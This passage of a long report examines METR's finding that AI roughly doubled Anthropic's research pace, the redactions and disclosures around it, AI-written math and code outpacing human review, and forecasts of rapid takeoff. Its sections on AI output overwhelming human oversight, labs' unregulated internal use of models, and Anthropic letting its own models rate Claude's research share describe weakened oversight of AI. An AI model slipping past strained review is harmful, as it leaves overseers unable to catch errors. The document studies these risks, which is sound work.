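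METR tried other ways of analysing the scores, such as using different tests or leaving out certain models, and got results between 1.1 and 2.9. Most were close to 2, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. But the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast, or Anthropic's competitors may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a poor comparison.

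### Why METR ruled out more computing power

Anthropic trains its models with more computing power each year, but it did so before October 2025 too, so the old trend already included steady growth in computing power. Computing power could explain a steeper line only if it had grown faster than before.

METR had Anthropic's figures for the computing power used in each kind of training, and is confident that faster growth in that computing power did not cause the acceleration. This is one of the report's firmest conclusions, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic does not publish the figures.

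AI laboratories spend money on computing for training, for experiments, and for running the AI systems that help their staff. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, the economists who stress diminishing returns in AI research, find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the recent acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI.

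The two explanations overlap. If Anthropic pays to run ten times as many copies of Claude on its research, it is both spending more on computing and using more AI. METR would presumably count the resulting progress as AI's contribution. But better models alone might not sustain the pace, so it would matter whether Anthropic could keep raising that spending.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

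METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra unit. Without AI, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The guess is about October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez says a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but could not explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, because Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time around when progress sped up.

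Claude mostly helps researchers rather than replacing them. One researcher told METR that the team had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." Anthropic's staff described early signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own, but METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

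The most dramatic figures METR heard came from informal polls on the company's Slack. Staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought, and because speeding up individual researchers does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

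There are other reasons to distrust such reports. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Answers also depend on the question asked. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) typically thought AI had tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These estimates can differ because some of the tasks that workers do faster may not be worth much.

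Counts of computer code have a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers each added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI tools became important, but the company says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies that each researcher became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree.

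The 12-fold figure is not necessarily inconsistent with a doubling of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimated how much AI must help researchers to double the company's overall progress. Her reasoning, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), has three steps:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
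2. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their productivity must rise by the square of that number, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more help. Cotra's rough figure is 10 times.

The match with 12 is weak support for either number, because Cotra's result depends on assumed figures and she says the true value could be much higher or lower. But her calculation shows how researchers could honestly report an enormous gain while the company as a whole moved only twice as fast.

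### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any information not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted material.

The missing evidence includes estimates of how fast algorithms have improved, intermediate measures of progress, forecasts for a future model, and details of what might hold research back. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% guess is missing too. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

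Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the dangers METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

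His reason is plausible, since competitors would value a description of exactly how a company doubled its progress. But Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and outsiders can't tell which redactions protected safety and which protected the business. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

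The redactions matter especially for predictions. METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more details. Tom Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), thinks the result rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits research, but that computing power could still limit it later.

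### Is Anthropic only catching up?

Toby Ord reads the AECI scores differently. According to Rodriguez, Ord points out that the first Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. If we allow for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

This is consistent with METR's finding about computing power. A company can increase its computing power at a steady average rate but use the increase in a few large steps. If one of those steps falls within a one-year period, the line for that year looks too steep.

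dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the data well. dprkay also thinks METR's analysis shows that a jump alone cannot explain the scores. So growth still accelerates under both alternative readings, but by less than METR estimates.

| Treatment of the scores | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
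|---|---|
| METR, with unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's figure for Haiku 5.5, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos and a steeper line | 1.63 |
| Ord, allowing for a one-off jump | 1.4 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, range across its other choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 speedup in the ECI mainly to OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models, trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025.

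If AI research assistants caused Anthropic's acceleration, it is odd that OpenAI's looked so similar a year earlier, when the assistants were much worse. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have received the same boost from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. If so, progress in the best models across all companies sped up only once, with OpenAI, and Anthropic then caught up.

Part of this is consistent with METR's view, because METR accepts that other causes mattered in late 2025. Its case then depends on those causes having faded by October 2026, leaving AI to keep up the pace. But OpenAI's faster growth continued long after 2024, before AI could have helped very much. So Anthropic's lasting acceleration is not strong evidence that AI sustained it.

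METR also has information that its critics lack. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, says the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic left in. Karthik Tadepalli checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. There is good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence that its speed fully doubled, and the 80% attribution to AI depends mostly on trusting METR.

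### Minutes at work, hours on tests

The writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts of very rapid progress rely on the wrong data. *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) argues that OpenAI's results on its own research tasks show little improvement. His November essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds newer figures from OpenAI and comparable ones from Google.

Google and OpenAI measured how often AI completed work that their own staff gave it. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is Naam's, and is higher than the company's own because he allowed for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon (the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time) doubled with roughly every five extra ECI points. Extending that pattern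 to current models gives a horizon of roughly six hours, which is 41 times Google's figure, or nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's.

Part of the gap is because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Even after a tenfold adjustment, the estimates from the index are still three or four times too long.

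A gap like this would not by itself slow progress. If real-world horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 33-fold in less than two years. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

Four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed. If staff give harder and vaguer work to better models, the success rate can stay the same while the models improve. OpenAI's figures are still useful because they cover the work that would have to speed up for AI to improve itself quickly.

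METR's assessment answers Naam on one point by showing that AI can probably speed up research a lot without completing long tasks alone. A researcher can test many more ideas with an assistant that is reliable for only fifteen minutes at a time, as long as the researcher chooses the ideas and checks the results. Progress may therefore have accelerated even if horizons inside companies are short.

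METR doesn't answer Naam's point about messy work. AECI uses tasks that are easy to check, and METR is unsure how well its finding applies to other tasks. If research still needs human judgement every few minutes, that will limit how much more AI can speed it up. Naam also says much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and METR's lower estimate of 1.4 partly supports this.

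He criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI. If both companies published the same monthly figures, outsiders could see whether Anthropic's higher scores had led to longer or more reliable work.

### Counting discoveries

Researchers can also look for acceleration in what AI helps people discover. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had changed the rate of discovery.

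A security flaw or a mathematical proof has value whether or not it resembles a test question, so these records avoid the main weakness of AECI. They also began before language models existed, so they give researchers a baseline that doesn't depend on one company's earlier models.

But a count gives equal weight to large and small discoveries. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers in 2026. If AI makes it easy to search for flaws, the count can jump without any comparable gain in fields where AI can't check its own answers. Proofs and algorithms may also appear months after the work that produced them, so recent changes show up late in a public record.

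Test scores and discoveries can give different impressions of the same period. METR notes that AI's scores in mathematics have not started rising much faster, even as AI has begun to help with famous unsolved problems. A system can become good enough to do something new while its score rises only slightly. In that case, AECI would understate the practical effect of AI progress, though it may overstate the effect on work that is harder to mark.

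### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

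METR had already criticised how Anthropic judged its progress. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey was small and its questions were too crude. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." It was less confident in this than before because its models were nearing full marks on its most concrete tests, according to Benzinga (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded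 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but someone who read only that Anthropic was below the threshold could not have known how close it was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models available in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

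In its filings for the share sale, Anthropic told investors in early November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said in a safety report that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The safety report covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing concerns the progress Anthropic expects to make.

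The filing doesn't independently confirm METR's result, because it is a judgement by the company that supplied METR's data and relies partly on models that don't exist yet. Anthropic also has reasons to overstate or understate the speed of progress, since investors may welcome faster progress while its own policy attaches safety obligations to it. McCandlish promised a separate report on the speed of progress at Anthropic "in the coming weeks".

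Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research led by Claude, with people still supervising, rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the rise could reflect the models' judgement as well as a real change in the work.

Anthropic warned investors in its early November filing that it had not always recognised a large acceleration quickly and might fail to again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

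## Can people and institutions keep track of the change?

Keeping track of AI means something different for each group, and each faces different obstacles. A specialist needs to know which new results in one field are true and useful. Staff at an AI laboratory need to understand what they are building well enough to notice when it goes wrong. A regulator needs to know what the leading systems can do, and what harm they might cause, early enough to act. Most other people need only a rough outline, such as what AI can do in their work and how far to trust it.

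### Mathematicians and the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased AI model. The manuscripts addressed 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each result took, on average, as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot.

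For some results, OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, says this was done for the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. But The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes The Economist as finding checking code for only 127 papers, and neither article explains the difference. By either count, most of the manuscripts had no machine-checked proof.

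A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two relied on it. It also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof and others only to clarify one. Those 17 are about 2% of the release, but hardly anyone had had time to read the rest.

Mathematicians had trouble following this work because there was too much of it, some of it was hard to understand, and OpenAI withheld information about it. People often confuse these three reasons.

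Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. But Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and considered only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a Lean proof. One specialist can manage seven papers, but keeping up is harder for mathematics as a whole, because each paper needs a reader who knows its specialty, and some specialties have very few people. A good paper in a large batch may also go unread if readers fall back on the classics, as Chu and Evans found they do in crowded fields.

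Experts can struggle to learn from a result even when there is only one paper to read. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Many experts wanted to read the paper, but NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians have learned very little from the 166-page proof, though they believe it is correct. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. Better filters or more readers would not fix this, because somebody has to turn the proof into an explanation. Some of the difficulty may come from bad writing rather than deep ideas, and OpenAI has promised clearer papers.

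OpenAI also withheld a lot of information. In September it said that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, but did not say which, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In October it published the solutions, but summarised the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups of results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted it to also publish the thousands of problems that the model had failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without them, outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem the model fails to solve. They also can't test the model themselves. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland as saying that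 claims that one AI agent solved a problem in one attempt should be treated as unverified until people can replicate the results.

When companies keep their strongest models internal, outsiders lose track because information doesn't circulate, rather than because it circulates too fast, as in the four-step claim. AI may also be slowing the spread of some ideas among mathematicians. According to The Week, researchers have stopped listing open conjectures at the end of their papers for fear that AI systems will collect and solve them. Others now publish too early, to get their results out before AI systems reach them.

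### More code, about the same amount of attention

Programmers face a problem of volume every day. They usually submit changes to a shared program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at an unnamed software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. They reached that target in the tenth month. The study's main estimate attributes a rise of about 46% to AI, though the exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

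The number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the amount of code.

| | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
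| Share that a reviewer approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

People did more work even though the percentages fell. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, and people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, and handled the extra load by approving twice as many as before without commenting.

He and his colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these checks would miss slower damage, such as code that works today but nobody on staff understands well enough to repair. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other firms will probably gain less output from AI.

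*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar pattern in public software projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Over that time, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on code with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other code. Multiplying these figures suggests that total commentary stayed about the same or rose by up to 30%. This calculation is rough because the figures come from slightly different samples, and some AI-written code may be wordier without needing more discussion. Still, both studies suggest that people gave about as much attention as before but spread it over much more code.

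AI-written code can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

AI companies are more exposed to this than most, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code. These are anecdotes, but they come from people expert enough to read the code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human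 oversight long before any of it becomes too difficult for an expert to understand.

They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without AI, much as students defend a thesis. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. They know of no published safety scheme for leading AI developers that requires this kind of evidence. Audits would suit laboratory staff, who have access to the work but too little time to read it. Audits would help outsiders less, since many of them lack access rather than time.

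### Yearly reports and tests that run out

Governments rely partly on the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain why the report's team began issuing updates between annual editions. When the first edition appeared in January 2025, reasoning models were new, and it was unclear how much they would matter. By autumn, every major developer was training its models to reason. Over the same months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%.

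This is good evidence that a yearly timetable is too slow for officials. But the team solved much of the problem by publishing more often, so it is poor evidence that officials can't keep up. Evidence about the effects of AI takes longer because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, productivity gains take time to appear and researchers need more time to collect and analyse the data. A study by He and colleagues, published in July 2026, covered code that developers had written up to April, which is fast for academic research. Even so, a regulator who waits for such studies will usually be reading about older models.

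The tests that measure AI progress also become useless quickly. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems hard enough to be research projects. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the test exhausted. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had since corrected errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43, but those changes cannot explain most of the rise.

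When models can solve nearly everything on a test, it shows that they have passed a certain level, but not how far past it they are or how fast they are still improving. METR's tasks have nearly reached that point. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI tried its model on more unsolved problems because the company's existing mathematics tests had become too easy for it. Unsolved problems won't run out soon, but they have no known answers to check against, so mathematicians had to do much of the work of measuring progress by checking the 722 manuscripts.

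Regulators also depend on what companies choose to reveal, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show. Bodkin and colleagues add that laboratories use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and that recent well-publicised incidents involved unreleased models. A law that takes effect only when a company releases a model doesn't cover this internal use. A duty to disclose it might help, but more frequent reports would not.

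### How fast does use spread?

For most people, AI starts to matter when an employer, a school or a hospital uses it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that this happens only as fast as organisations can change, even if laboratories improve their models very quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, adopting those products, and the slower process of adjusting working practices and laws.

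Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. To benefit, they had to redesign buildings, move machines and retrain workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If they are right, the public and lawmakers have far more time to keep up than they would expect from the laboratories' announcements.

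The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. About 18% did in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, a rise of half a percentage point a month. At that pace, half of American businesses would use AI by early 2031. Over the same eight months, time horizons that doubled every four months would have quadrupled. Adoption may speed up, because new technologies often spread fastest after a slow start, but so far these figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well.

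They are a blunt measure, though. A three-person bakery counts as one firm, and so does a bank. A firm counts as a user whether it occasionally drafts an advert with a chatbot or, like the company that He and colleagues studied, attributes about 90% of its pull requests to AI. AI could therefore take over a lot of work without changing the share of firms that use it.

Individuals have moved faster. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People had taken up personal computers and the internet more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most people used generative AI only occasionally, so it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Some occupations have since come to use AI much more often.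 More than 70% of software developers reported using it every day in 2026, according to a survey by the programming website Stack Overflow that He and colleagues cite. But programmers are an extreme case, since they already work on computers and can often test the AI's answer immediately.

Organisations slow things down. Even with unlimited tools and an order from the top, the company studied by He and colleagues took ten months to double its output. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller rise could have been chance. Old code seems to hold back AI as old buildings held back electric motors. Still, ten months is much shorter than the 40 years that factories needed.

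Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies less to AI research. A laboratory that uses its own AI to build the next model doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to reorganise. The public might then have time to adjust to AI at work but know less about what the newest systems can do.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests judging whether society is coping by whether law, education and labour markets adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. He argues that institutions eventually absorbed every earlier upheaval, including printing, industrialisation and nuclear weapons. American firms' adoption of AI looks like the slower kind of change, whereas mathematicians had to start coping with the 722 manuscripts overnight. A single profession can therefore be overwhelmed while most of the economy is not. The history is also only partly reassuring, because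 institutions took decades to adapt to printing, and people who lived through those decades did not necessarily keep up.

### Can AI help people keep up?

If AI could read, check and explain as well as it writes, people could follow more with the same effort. The best evidence that it can help comes from machine-checked proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company's model wrote a Lean proof for each result in an earlier set of ten. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the three manuscripts withdrawn from the larger release had no Lean proofs. Three cases are very few, but Lean is designed to catch this kind of error. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the machine-checked manuscripts first.

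A Lean proof shows whether the logic is sound. It doesn't show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the one in the paper, and writing a proof in Lean doesn't make it easier to learn from. Lean therefore helps when there is too much to check, but hardly at all when work is hard to understand or a company withholds information.

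AI can also help people find out what others already know. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom had listed as open on his website because he didn't know of any solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how an OpenAI manager then mistakenly announced the solutions as new discoveries, and Bloom corrected him. The mathematician Terence Tao considers literature searches among the most useful things AI can do for his field in the near term.

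AI's opinions are harder to use. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that when its author, a mathematician, asked ChatGPT about some of the new results, it called at least one of the most prominent "a serious hallucination". Either OpenAI's unreleased model had produced a false proof or its public model had rejected a correct one, and a reader who isn't an expert can't tell which. AI summaries are also hard for non-experts to check. The RAND team that used language models to draft its review caught the invented citations because its members knew the subject, but most people who want a summary don't know the subject well enough to do that.

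People may also understand less when AI does the reading for them. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which programmers learned to use unfamiliar software tools. Those who had AI help understood the tools less well and, on average, were not significantly faster. Such help can leave people less prepared to judge later tasks, even if it helps them complete the current one.

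Specialists whose work can be checked by machine therefore have the most to gain from AI assistance. Regulators and the public would mostly depend on summaries and opinions, and the evidence that AI helps with these is much weaker.

### The feeling of being overtaken

The American writer Alvin Toffler used the term "future shock", the title of his 1970 book, for the stress and disorientation that people suffer when they go through too much change in too short a time. He also helped to popularise the phrase "information overload".

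The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has developed a more detailed account since the 2000s. He argues that modern societies have to keep growing and speeding up just to stay as they are, as when a company must raise its output every year to keep its place in the market. He also describes a "contraction of the present", in which people can rely on their expectations for shorter and shorter periods. For example, a skill that once lasted a whole career may now last ten years.

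Rosa also explains why technology that saves time can leave people more hurried. Suppose a letter takes ten minutes to write and an email takes five. Someone who used to write ten letters a day and now writes forty emails spends 200 minutes on them instead of 100. The extra pressure comes from the number of messages, so it would keep growing if people sent more of them, even if email itself stopped improving.

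The feeling of speed is weak evidence that technology is changing faster. Toffler published *Future Shock* shortly before growth in American total factor productivity slowed sharply. More than sixty years earlier, Henry Adams thought that the average mind could no longer keep up. People can even misjudge the speed of their own work, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

How news arrives also affects how fast change feels. If OpenAI had released its 722 manuscripts evenly over a year, mathematicians would have received about 14 a week. The total to check would have been the same, but the initial shock would have been much smaller.

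## How fast do forecasters expect takeoff to be?

Forecasters estimate the speed of takeoff by surveying people, extending current trends, or simulating how AI research would change as AI did more of the work. They can use any of these methods to forecast either when AI will reach roughly human-level ability or how quickly it will improve from there. One forecaster might expect AI to match human researchers in 2028 and then improve slowly, while another might not expect it to match them until 2045 but think it will reach superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at almost everything) within months after that. Most published forecasts are about when AI will reach human level, though how quickly it improves afterwards matters more for whether anyone could follow.

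### What surveys have found

The most direct survey question about takeoff speed dates from 2012 and 2013, when the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups with an interest in AI to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist one day. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years after that, and within thirty. The median answers from the 170 people who replied were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. Among the most-cited AI researchers, they were 5% and 50%.

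In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their survey produced the dates of 2047 for AI outperforming humans and 2116 for AI automating all labour. They also asked about the argument that an intelligence explosion would occur if AI did nearly all research and development, because the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. A little over half of those who answered thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, but fewer than a third considered it likely.

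The question doesn't specify when AI will do nearly all research, so someone who expects that to happen in 2080 can agree with the argument. It also concerns technology in general, and a researcher might expect AI to improve ten times as fast while medicine and energy do not. The answers are now best treated as a baseline, because they came before reasoning models and before AI wrote most of the code at leading laboratories.

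In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys of forecasters, published a small pilot study on acceleration. They asked 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters (people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. This would require two years of progress at three times the earlier pace.

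The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. The experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

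The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The study asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent such events, whereas experts generally assumed that acceleration on this scale meant AI could do almost any intellectual work.

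The medians are not very reliable because they come from only 18 people, some of whom seem to have understood the questions differently. METR's later finding about Anthropic doesn't settle who was right, because it covers only one company, shows something closer to a doubling than a tripling, and uses 2024 and 2025 as its baseline.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected from a much larger panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

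The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it did happen, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The panel's answers to two other questions give some idea of how much change its members expect. In the first survey, in summer 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI could, for example, compress years of research into days or weeks. In spring 2026, panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, on which electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The average chance given to level 10 was 11% among experts and 8.5% among superforecasters. A takeoff to far beyond human ability would presumably be a 10, so the panel seems to think one is unlikely before 2040, though far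 from impossible.

### Extending a trend

The AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo directs, became known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of a rapid takeoff. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) explains several forecasting methods. One is to extrapolate the revenue of leading AI companies, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The problem with this method is that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

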